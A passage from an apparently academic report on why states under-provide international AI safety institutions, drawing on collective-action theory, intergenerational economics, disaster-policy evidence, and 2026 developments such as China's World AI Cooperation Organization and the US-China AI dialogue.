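History offers some support for this reply. Governments created the World Bank to finance reconstruction after the Second World War, but the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for Europe, soon took over most of that work. According to Gray, the Bank spent the 1950s on a narrow range of infrastructure loans, then turned itself into a development institution in the 1960s and grew rapidly. The OEEC, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid, lost its purpose when the money ran out. Its members kept meeting for several years and achieved little,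 but the meetings gave them a place to renegotiate its role. In 1961 it became the OECD, which compares and advises on economic policy.

In both cases, however, the original job was finished or somebody else had taken it over, whereas the dangers of advanced AI remain. ECOWAS did not free West African trade by becoming good at peacekeeping, and an AI safety institute would not prevent a catastrophe by becoming good at promoting industry. Adaptation helps only if the new mandate still includes the old task. The American centre meets this condition for now, because it still has agreements to evaluate models before release, but the Paris summit largely did not.

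Gray adds that even an inactive organisation can be useful, because it preserves legal authority, records and contacts at low cost, and its members can revive it when politics change. This is probably less true for AI than for trade or defence. An inspectorate's legal powers could still be valid after twenty years without use, but its knowledge of how to test a model would soon be out of date, and the staff who had it would have found other jobs.

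### Dues that fall due every year

After an institution is founded, its members face another collective-action problem every time a budget falls due. Suppose an institution has ten members, each of which pays its dues in 98% of years, independently of the others. The chance that all ten pay in a given year is about 82%, but the chance that all ten pay every year for a decade is only about 13%. Most institutions can absorb a missed payment, and because every member knows this, each is tempted to skip its own.

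Withholding dues is also an easier way to free ride than leaving. A state that withdraws usually has to give six months' to a year's notice and keep paying its dues during that time. It also loses its vote and attracts headlines. A state that pays late or only in part can keep its seat, at least for a while. The drawbacks of leaving, which are supposed to keep members in, do little to prevent this because the state has not left.

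von Borzyskowski and Vabulas list delayed and unpaid American dues among the ways in which the United States has disrupted UN bodies. In the organisations that Gray studied, decline often followed the same course. Members stopped paying and sent fewer and less senior delegates, until the organisation could no longer hire staff or hold meetings that mattered.

Members that support an institution after another member leaves may later leave themselves, as happened at UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency. When the United States left in 1996, UNIDO lost a quarter of its budget. It cut staff and reorganised, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland pledged extra money. But Britain left in 2012, and eight more countries followed over the next five years, including France and Denmark. UNIDO survived, but it had lost many of the countries best able to pay for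 it.

The other members of an AI inspectorate could cover one country's unpaid dues, but they could not make up for a refusal by the United States or China to admit inspectors.

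## When the beneficiaries are future people

In the examples so far, the states that paid for an institution also enjoyed the benefit. An AI safety institution might instead mainly protect people who are not yet born. It would then be a forward intergenerational good, something an earlier generation pays for and a later one enjoys. This suggests a further reason why states might found too little, and the argument for it has three premises:

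1. Future people can neither pay the founders nor do anything for them in return.
2. Founders act mainly for themselves and their contemporaries.
3. Most of the benefit of an AI safety institution falls on future people.

If all three are true, founders will weigh the whole cost against a small part of the benefit, even if they have overcome free riding among themselves. The argument fits climate change better than it fits AI.

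### Generations that never meet

In *A Perfect Moral Storm*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2006) describes the starkest form of the problem. He imagines generations that do not overlap, each of which decides how much to pollute. Almost every generation would prefer that all of them limit their pollution rather than that none do. But when its turn comes, each does better by polluting, whatever the others do. Gardiner calls this the pure intergenerational problem.

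Suppose that holding back lowers a generation's payoff by 2 and raises the next generation's by 5. If every generation holds back, each has a net gain of 3 except the first, which loses 2 because no earlier generation held back for its benefit.

In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, everyone prefers cooperation by all to cooperation by none, so each party has a reason to seek a way to secure cooperation, such as an agreement with penalties. Gardiner's first generation has no such reason, because it is better off if nobody ever cooperates. When it refuses, the second generation gets no benefit from it and is in the same position as the first, so it refuses too, as does each generation after it.

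The usual remedies also fail, because generations that never coexist cannot sign a contract, set up a court or return a favour. *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* (Arrhenius, 1999) makes a similar point about moral theories that rest on mutual advantage: the living gain nothing by saving for later generations, who cannot threaten them.

States facing an ordinary collective-action problem have a motive to create a body that can penalise free riders, because they would all gain from it. Gardiner doubts that living people have this motive for climate change, because a fully adequate global regime is probably not in their interests.

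He adds that the countries of each generation face two different problems. They can look for the policy that is best for people alive now, or for the one that is best for present and future citizens together. The first probably requires much smaller cuts in emissions, so a successful treaty is not proof that countries have protected future people. Similarly, an AI inspectorate could reduce risk to a level that living people find acceptable but that is higher than their descendants would have chosen.

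Gardiner also suspects that people find it convenient to focus on disputes between countries, because they can then negotiate weak agreements and celebrate them as achievements without ever admitting that they are exploiting future generations.

### Pensions and the future

Real generations overlap, and old people depend on younger ones for pensions and care. Gardiner thinks this complicates the problem without solving it. The economist Antonio Rangel is more hopeful, and shows in *Forward and Backward Intergenerational Goods* (2003) how overlap could lead even selfish people to invest in a future they will not see.

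In Rangel's model, each generation is young, then middle-aged, then old. The middle-aged decide how much to spend on goods that benefit people who are old now, such as pensions, and on goods that benefit later generations, such as a cleaner environment. If they were deciding only on goods for later generations, they would spend nothing. Pensions are easier to sustain because the middle-aged will soon be old and will want the next generation to treat them as they treated their parents.

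In Rangel's solution, the next generation pays a pension only to people who have paid both for their parents' pensions and for the forward good. Withholding a pension from people who broke this rule saves the younger generation money, so the threat is credible.

Suppose that pensions cost each generation 4 in middle age and are worth 10 to it in old age. The pension system leaves each generation 6 better off, so the threat of losing a pension can make it pay up to 6 for the forward good. In Rangel's more general version, a generation keeps to a steady arrangement if

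*V*(*w* − *b* − *f*) + *B*(*b*) ≥ *V*(*w*) + *B*(0)

Here *w* is its lifetime wealth, *b* is what it spends on pensions and *f* is what it spends on the forward good. *V* is the value of what it can buy for itself with the rest of its money, and *B* is the value of the pension it receives.

This condition does not depend on how much later generations value the forward good. Each generation enjoys whatever its predecessors paid for, regardless of what it does itself, and selfish people do not count what their own spending will be worth to others. In the example, a generation will pay 3 for a forward good whether its descendants value it at 4 or at 4,000, and will refuse to pay 7 in either case. If people behaved like this, advocates of an AI safety institution would gain nothing by proving how much it would help the distant future, and would do better to reduce its cost.

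The arrangement is also worse for the generation that starts it than for the others. Suppose a generation gives up 3 units to provide the forward good, which is worth 9 units to each later generation.

| Generation | Net gain from pensions alone | Net gain from pensions tied to the forward good |
|---|---|---|
| First to pay | 6 | 3 |
| Each later one | 6 | 12 |

Once a generation's pension is tied to its funding of the forward good, the first generation funds the good, because refusing would cost it a pension worth more than the money it saves. But it has no reason to create the tie, since it would be better off with pensions alone. Its children do, because they would enjoy the forward good, and they can demand the tie because they will soon decide about their parents' pensions. They can make this demand only if the benefit arrives early enough for people already alive to want it.

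A founding cost makes the difference sharper. Suppose that the forward good is an institution that costs each generation 3 to run and costs the first generation another 5 to found. The first generation would then pay 12 in all for a pension worth 10, so it would refuse. Every later generation would have kept the institution going and gained 12 from the arrangement. Keohane's claim that institutions are easier to maintain than to create can therefore hold between generations as well as between states.

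Rangel does not claim that voters make this connection. Parents seem to understand that the way they treat their children affects how their children will treat them, but pensions and the environment do not appear linked in public debate. Rangel suggests a constitutional rule requiring a minimum amount of spending on future generations for every dollar spent on the elderly. Guaranteeing pensions alone would do harm, because people certain of their pensions have nothing to lose by neglecting the future.

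In an earlier working-paper version of the study, Rangel (2000) suggests that the approach could also help explain the politics of environmental treaties. The approach would be harder to use for an international institution than for a national programme, because young voters can refuse to support their own parents' pensions but have no such leverage over old people in another country whose government stays out of the institution.

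A government could make future people pay for an AI safety institution by financing it with bonds that later taxpayers repay. But Rangel points out that people who can make their descendants pay have just as much reason to take the money and do nothing for them in return. Borrowing also cannot cover the political burden of founding the institution.

### How much people will give up for later generations

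Founders would need nothing in return if they cared enough about later generations, and many people do care to some extent. *Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) measured this in an experiment with Americans recruited through an online labour market.

The players formed groups of five, each representing a generation. Each group received a pool of 100 units worth real money, from which each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group, there was an 80% chance that another would follow. Players who held back gained nothing for themselves or their own group, whereas players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiments shared in the loss if they failed.

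When players decided individually, 68% of them took 10 units or fewer. But only 4 of the 18 pools that had a second group were still full for that group, and none was still full for a fourth. A minority of players caused most of the depletion. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total of 60 is enough to exhaust the pool.

Hauser and colleagues then let other groups vote. Each of the five players proposed an amount, and all of them had to take the median proposal. All 20 pools survived to the end of their games. Selfish players would have voted to take everything, so this result depended on a majority willing to give something up.

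Much of the vote's effect came from the majority rule itself. If 68% of people want to take 10 units, the rest want to take 20, and groups of five form at random, all five members hold back in only about 15% of groups, but at least three, a majority, do in about 81%. Voting also raised the share of people who held back to 88%, probably because nobody had to fear being the only one to do so. At that rate, about 99% of groups have a majority for holding back.

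The benefit largely disappeared when the vote bound only three of the five players and left the other two free to take what they liked. In simulations that drew on the players' decisions, 84% of pools lasted 15 generations when the vote bound everyone, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three players.

International politics is closer to the partial vote, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. Hauser and colleagues compare the partial vote to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. If ten states agreed to limit dangerous AI development but the two states with the most computing power stayed out, the ten could be as public-spirited as the players and still fail.

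The experiment is otherwise weak evidence about states. The players could earn at most a dollar beyond their fee, and none gained by getting ahead of a rival. They also decided for themselves, whereas a head of government decides for a whole country and may lose office for asking it to make sacrifices.

### Voters who reward relief

Election results are therefore better evidence of what leaders can do without losing votes. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares each county's results in the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal spending on natural disasters there. Voters rewarded relief spending, giving the president's party about 0.8 percentage points more of a county's vote when relief there rose from $1 to $10 per person. Healy and Malhotra calculate that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief.

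Spending on disaster preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on the vote. Yet each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Each year, the government spent an average of $195 million on preparedness and $3.05 billion on relief.

Voters seem to reward money that they personally receive. When Healy and Malhotra separated relief payments to individuals from collective relief, such as help with clearing debris, only the payments to individuals won votes. Their tests also suggest that disregard for the future doesn't explain why voters fail to reward preparedness. About half of the benefit of preparedness arrived within one election cycle, and even projects that began and ended within a single presidential term won no votes.

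For an AI safety institution, the problem may be worse than short-sightedness. A government might get no credit for founding one even if the benefit arrived before the next election, because people would receive no money from it and its greatest success would be a catastrophe that did not happen.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that the public does want prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% said that the government should put disaster prevention ahead of relief, and 20% said the opposite. Even in the least supportive groups, such as people with little trust in government, a majority preferred prevention. Gilens and colleagues also found that local and state ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures. This matters because people may tell a survey that they support something they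 would not pay for.

Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters don't reward prevention because they seldom hear about it. Relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while a new flood wall attracts little attention. Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than about prevention.

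Both findings can be true, because people can want prevention without knowing which politician provided it. If so, founders could improve their chances by publicising what an institution does. But all this evidence comes from one democracy and concerns spending that mostly protects the voters' own towns. Nobody in these studies had to decide whether to fund a body that would protect foreigners equally, or whether to accept foreign inspectors. The studies also provide little evidence about China, whose leaders do not face competitive elections.

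### What living people would gain

The premise that most of the benefit falls on future people is much stronger for climate change than for AI. The climate responds slowly to emissions. Gardiner notes that by 2000 the world was already committed to at least another 0.5°C of warming, on top of the 0.6°C observed by then. People who burn fuel today will not live to see much of the damage. AI could cause harm without such a delay. If a criminal group used a model to design a pathogen, the dead would include contemporaries of the people who built the model.

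Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They consider a package of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would reduce the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people.

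| Step in the calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life, the lowest official American figure | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today, if the benefit comes after ten years and the discount rate is 7% a year | $646 billion |
| Part that goes to Americans alive in 2025 | About $517 billion |

The package is therefore worth its cost even if we count only the benefits to Americans alive today. Several assumptions, such as the high discount rate and the low value per life, are deliberately cautious.

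The weakest figure is the 0.1-point reduction, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. For living Americans, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 points. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 is a better estimate, but nobody can check this against experience, because no catastrophe on this scale has happened.

Most of the money in the package would go to biological defences. An AI inspectorate could justify its budget with a smaller reduction in risk. At the top of Curl's range, $500 million a year, it would cost $5 billion over ten years. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, it would be worth that much to living Americans if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 100,000. But its rules may cost more than its budget. If they also cost American companies $500 billion in delayed products and idle data centres, the inspectorate would have to reduce the risk by about 1 in 1,000 to be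 worth it.

If prevention benefits people alive today far more than it costs them, neglect of future people cannot be the main reason governments do so little. Shulman and Thornley instead blame free riding among contemporaries, a more familiar problem.

### How short timelines change the argument

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity's long-term prospects within a century. They spread the total risk evenly over the decades, but acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI might be more than ten years away.

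Recent forecasts put powerful AI much closer. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). If these dates are roughly right, the dangerous period will begin within the lifetimes of most people alive today, and during the current American presidential term, which runs until January 2029.

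These are forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and a catastrophe might come much later or never. The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply in November, which shows how far such dates can move. The forecasts still matter to the argument about future people because they affect who would benefit.

Suppose an institution would bring one country a total benefit of 100 and cost that country 50 to found. The government has four years left in office, and the share of the population made up of people alive today falls steadily to zero over 80 years. The table ignores discounting and rounds to whole numbers.

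| When the benefit arrives | To living people, during the government's term | To living people, after the term | To people not yet born |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over 100 years | 4 | 36 | 60 |
| Evenly over 10 years | 39 | 55 | 6 |
| Over the same 10 years, but the institution takes four years to open | 0 | 55 | 5 |

If the benefit of 100 is spread over a century, living people receive 40, which is less than the cost of 50. A government that cared equally about every living citizen would still refuse to found the institution, because it would not count the 60 that goes to future people.

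If the danger is concentrated in the next ten years, living people receive a benefit of 94. That gives them ample reason to found the institution for their own sakes, so the case for it hardly depends on benefits to people not yet born. But a government that looks only at its own term counts a benefit of only 39 and still refuses to found it.

The last row assumes the founding takes four years, as the IAEA's did. The country then loses the first four years of protection, and the government gets nothing before it leaves office. Living people still receive 55, barely more than the cost. If the founding took five years, as CERN's did, they would receive only 45, and the institution would no longer be worth it for them. Short timelines therefore give living people more of the benefit but may leave too little time to secure it.

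### What still goes wrong

Even if AI arrives soon, three difficulties remain. The first is that governments think in the short term. A leader who pushes for a treaty may lose political support immediately, while a successor may open the institution and take the credit. Living people would benefit from the treaty, so governments that neglect it are failing to represent their current citizens, and better-informed voters could reduce this problem.

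Governments also leave out most of the value of later lives. The total of 100 in the example covers only people who would be alive to benefit during the years of danger, not those who would never exist if a catastrophe ended humanity. Longtermists, who are especially concerned that humanity's long-term future goes well, often regard the loss of those future lives as far greater than all the other losses.

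Shulman and Thornley think this omission makes less practical difference than it seems to. Many of the best measures for protecting the distant future also save living people cheaply, so a government that counted only the living would adopt them anyway. Further measures would then add less protection. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of escaping, and an escape has a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Whichever is adopted first removes half a percentage point of risk, but the other then removes only a quarter of a point.

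This reasoning is convincing for research and monitoring, which are cheap, but less so for measures that slow AI down, which may impose large losses on living people. Shulman and Thornley themselves mention that very cautious regulation could deprive people of new cures. Suppose a year's delay would cost living Americans $1 trillion and reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On the earlier figures, the reduction is worth only about $517 billion to them, so they would reject the delay. If they also gave substantial weight to later lives, they might accept it. Living people could also disagree among themselves, since an eighty-year-old has more reason than a child to want medical advances quickly.

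The neglect of future people therefore matters most for the strictest institutions. It poorly explains the lack of a well-funded body that tests models, but better explains the lack of a body that can stop the development of models living people want.

Finally, founders set rules for future people who had no vote on them. The five states that took permanent seats on the UN Security Council in 1945 gave those seats a veto, including over changes to the UN Charter, and the arrangement is still in place. An AI institution might similarly reserve power for the countries that happened to lead in 2026, or define dangerous models in a way that new methods make obsolete.

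Founders can also pass on costs, as the IAEA's founders did by leaving inspections to later budgets. The taxpayers who have paid for those inspections may well think they were worth the money. But future people do contribute to institutions, by paying running costs that others chose for them. Founders could give them more say by requiring a review of the rules every ten years, though each review would give governments another chance to hold out for better terms.

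### Commissioners and other remedies

Some countries have tried to give future people a representative. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could request information from public bodies and comment on proposed laws. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament did not appoint another. Hungary created a similar post in 2008, with powers to investigate environmental complaints, but merged it into the general ombudsman's office in 2012. Wales passed a law in 2015 that requires public bodies to consider the needs of future generations. Wales also has a commissioner who advises and monitors these bodies but cannot overrule them.

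Two of the three offices lost their independence within about five years. This vulnerability is hard to avoid, because the people such an office might inconvenience also decide whether it survives. The Welsh office, which has little power to obstruct the government, had a second commissioner by 2023. Three cases are too few to show that weaker offices last longer, but governments have an obvious motive to get rid of an office that can delay their plans.

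A national commissioner could urge a government to support an AI safety institution but could not negotiate one. The UN's members came closer to international representation in September 2024, when they adopted a Declaration on Future Generations. The declaration is not binding, and it only took note of a proposal to appoint a special envoy.

Shulman and Thornley prefer to persuade living people. They argue that governments should count whatever citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons when comparing costs and benefits. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 each per year for humanity's long-term prospects, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, more than three times Curl's highest estimate for an inspectorate. Opinions on the subject seem fairly easy to shift. In a survey Shulman and Thornley cite, the share of people who judged human extinction uniquely bad rose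 from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences.

However, people can tell a researcher that extinction is bad without paying anything to prevent it, and some may be willing to pay only if enough others do too. A government can meet that condition within its own country by taxing everyone, but when countries have to pay, each government has to rely on the others' promises.

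## When the founders are a few states

Promises are easier to rely on when they come from one or two governments rather than nine. Olson thought small groups are better than large ones at providing public goods for themselves, and that it also helps if one or two members want the good much more than the rest do. If he is right, the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI computing power, may be able to found a safety institution by themselves. But they are also each other's main rivals, and rivals may turn down a deal that benefits both sides.

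### The smallest group that gains

Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by providing the whole good alone. In *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling asked more generally how many members must act together to benefit even if nobody else helps. The political scientist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that this number matters more than the size of the whole group. If two states would gain by founding an institution on their own, it makes little difference whether eight or 180 others contribute nothing.

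Suppose two large states would each gain 30 from an AI safety body and eight small ones would each gain 5. The total is 100, the same as if ten equal states each gained 10.

| Founding cost | Smallest group that gains: two large and eight small states | Smallest group that gains: ten equal states |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | One large state | Three |
| 50 | Both large states | Six |
| 70 | Both large states and three small ones | Eight |

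If founding the body costs 25, a large state that pays for it alone has a net gain of 5, but it would gain 30 if the other large state paid instead. Paying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of the other state paying is below one in six. If each state pays with exactly that probability, there is a 69% chance that neither does. They can try again later, so the likely result is a delay.

If the institution costs 50, each large state is pivotal. If they split the cost, each pays 25 and comes out 5 ahead, so paying is worthwhile if the other is more than 83% likely to pay. One partner who is 90% reliable is enough, whereas each of the ten equal states needed partners more reliable than that.

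The small states gain 5 each without paying anything, as much as the large states gain after paying for everything. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. He and Richard Zeckhauser found signs of it in NATO, where larger members spent a greater share of their national income on defence (*An Economic Theory of Alliances*, 1966). However, the United States also had military commitments elsewhere.

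If the cost is 70, the large states need at least three of the eight small ones to contribute. Each small state can hope that three others will do so, and the incentive to free ride returns.

The protection of the ozone layer shows how much it can help if one state gains by acting alone. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett cites American government estimates from the 1980s that cutting ozone-destroying chemicals would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, even if no other country followed. With the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty limiting these chemicals, the benefits would be about $3.6 trillion. The United States therefore had good reason to lead whatever others did.

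### When rivals compare their gains

So far, each state has cared only about what it gains itself. A state may also care about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with its rivals. It may fear that a rival will turn a larger gain into military power, or simply want to stay ahead. The political scientist Duncan Snidal examined how this affects cooperation in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991). In a simple version of his model, a state's payoff is

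(1 − *r*) × *g* + *r* × (*g* − *a*)

where *g* is its own gain, *a* is the average gain of all other states and *r* is the weight it puts on its lead over them. Suppose two states each gain 5 from a deal, nobody else gains anything, and *r* is 0.8.

| Number of states in the world | Payoff to each of the two partners |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 4.6 |

If the partners are the only two states, neither gets ahead of the other, and each values its gain of 5 at only a fifth of that amount. If there are eight other states, both partners pull ahead of them, and the deal is worth almost as much to the partners as it would be if they cared only about their own gains. Snidal concluded that relative gains seriously hinder cooperation between two rivals but matter much less when there are many states.

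An equal deal is still worth something to both rivals, but an unequal one may not be worth it to the state that gains less. When two rivals with an *r* of 0.8 divide a gain of 10, each insists on at least 4.4. If the split is 6 to 4, the state with the smaller gain has a payoff of −0.8 and refuses. In a world of ten states, each would accept as little as 0.8. Concern about relative gains therefore leaves two rivals with far fewer acceptable terms, and possibly none if the benefits are hard to divide.

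Concerns about relative gains also make the risk of cheating much more serious. Suppose that a cheat gains 12 while the state that kept the deal loses 3. A state that cares only about its own gains will accept the deal if the chance of being cheated is below about 62%. With an *r* of 0.8 and only one rival, it will accept only if the chance is below about 7%. Two rivals would therefore need very reliable inspections, which are the most likely to reveal too much.

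Snidal's result is encouraging for AI only if governments compare themselves with many others. A government worried about losing the lead probably compares itself with the one country that could take it, so the first row of the table best matches how the United States and China see each other, and the existence of almost 200 other states does not help them much.

Relative gains can also give states a reason to join. In the world of ten states, a state that stays out of the deal gains nothing while two others gain 5 each, so its payoff is −0.9. Snidal thought states might therefore cooperate to avoid falling behind others that do. The likely result is rival clubs, each with a leader and its partners.

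Two hostile founders can still agree on real restraint. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846. The Soviet Union accepted the larger cut because the treaty also removed the American missiles that could reach it from Western Europe. But each side could count the missiles the other destroyed, and neither expected these missiles to make it richer.

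If a body has only two potential founders and needs both, each also has a veto. Either can block it or demand most of the benefit in return for joining. If it had ten potential founders and needed only eight, two could refuse and the others could still go ahead.

### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

In 2026 China did what Olson would expect of a large state that gains enough to take the lead. It had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2025. For a year, no country formally announced it would join, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). On 16 July 2026, the eve of the next conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Kazakhstan,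 Laos and Pakistan each sent a deputy prime minister to sign, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended.

Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that Dominica signed on 30 July, and that Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed the next day. That brought the number of signatories to 37 in about two weeks. The United States and the other Western countries did not sign.

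The organisation has a broad mandate. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), it is an independent intergovernmental body, based in Shanghai, that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It aims to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". Safety is one of several aims, and the announcement mentions neither rules for labs nor inspections.

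The ministry calls the signatories founding members, but its announcement doesn't specify how many ratifications would bring the agreement into force or include an opening date. A treaty that needs only a few ratifications can take effect within months, while the test ban treaty is still not in force after thirty years.

China's stated reasons are about fairness. At a UN meeting in July, Chinese representatives presented its cheap, open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality between countries. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China valued the UN's central role in governing AI (Xinhua, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部*, 2026). In November, the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. Asked about it, another spokesperson called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*,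 2026).

These reasons may be sincere, but they also suit China. It gets the headquarters, a leading position among developing countries and probably more users for its models. An Asian diplomat told Reuters that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries" that are falling behind in AI. The other founders get a seat and may hope for training and technology.

The founding therefore only partly supports Olson's argument. One large state took the lead and dozens of smaller ones joined without giving up much, as Olson predicted. But the benefits that attracted them seem to be mostly influence and help with AI, which members can keep from outsiders. There is little evidence yet that China was willing to make sacrifices for a safer world that would benefit everyone, including the United States.

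### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US-China dialogue brings together the right states to found a body that restrains the most capable labs. The Biden administration held talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. The two countries held their first AI talks under President Trump in September 2026, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

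After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their announcements differed in wording. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, and said that both sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* refers to AI. The United States promised the next exchange "by November", and China promised it "in November".

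Some people compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). By mid-November, the governments had still not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

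Some on the Chinese side wanted to settle these questions in November. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, draws on a conversation with someone involved in the negotiations. It expected three topics:

- a shared scale of AI risks, including a definition of a major one
- rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if a government fails to report one
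- a larger role for other countries.

On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a similar but softer agenda. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had talked "at a technical level" but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026).

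Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not defined "minimum", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent added that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The agreement extends a pledge that Biden and Xi made in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons and also had no means of verification.

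It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and neither government appears to have announced by early December that it had happened. Washington could argue that the technical talks Rubio mentioned met its looser deadline. The public results so far are a channel whose rules have not been published and a military pledge with no verification. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

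The same two governments did better on trade. Their Board of Trade, which they agreed to create in May, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to the Chinese commerce ministry. Its specific job is to reduce tariffs on about $30 billion of each country's goods. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), the consultant George Chen said that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip export controls. Both governments can measure the benefits of lower tariffs, and farm goods are unlikely to decide which country leads in AI.

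Washington is open about wanting to keep its lead. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to protect that lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the UN in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs. Bessent also argues on safety grounds that the lead of American labs is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using in cyberattacks (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

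Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In Snidal's model, a state with one rival will accept a loss if it is smaller than *r* times the loss it causes the rival. With an *r* of 0.8, it would give up $7 billion in chip sales to cost its rival $10 billion. A government that cared only about its own safety might also keep chips from a country it expected to misuse them, so the restrictions don't prove that Washington thinks this way. But they make it harder for Beijing to believe that a joint limit on AI would bind both sides equally.

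Bessent insists that the military pledge has nothing to do with competition. He may be right, which would help explain why the two leaders could agree on it. Promising to keep humans involved in major operations doesn't make either country fall behind the other, at least while commanders would want humans involved anyway.

### Asking little of the leaders

In both cases, states agreed on something that required little change from the countries whose labs create most of the risk. The UN panel and the Global Dialogue also fit this pattern, which suggests that a body is easiest to found when it requires little of those countries.

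In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom described a similar pattern in treaties generally. They argued that states keep most of their agreements largely because most require little more than the states would have done anyway. High compliance, like a long list of signatories, can be a sign that a treaty is shallow.

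Suppose the two large states are now the only ones with frontier labs. Under a strict body, each would gain 30 in safety but lose 28 from models it must delay or give up. Each of the eight small states would gain 5 and lose nothing. Under a thin body, which only holds meetings, every state would gain a tenth as much, and each large state would lose 0.5.

| | Thin body | Strict body |
|---|---|---|
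| Net gain to each of the two leaders | 2.5 | 2 |
| Net gain to each of the eight others | 0.5 | 5 |
| Net gain to all ten together | 9 | 44 |

The leaders slightly prefer the thin body, and they decide which one gets founded. Their choice leaves the other eight states worse off by a total of 36. Both leaders may still care about safety, since each would found the strict body if it were the only option.

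Offering a thin body therefore has both a benefit and a drawback. It gives the leaders something to sign, but once they have signed, they can tell voters and other governments that they have dealt with the problem.

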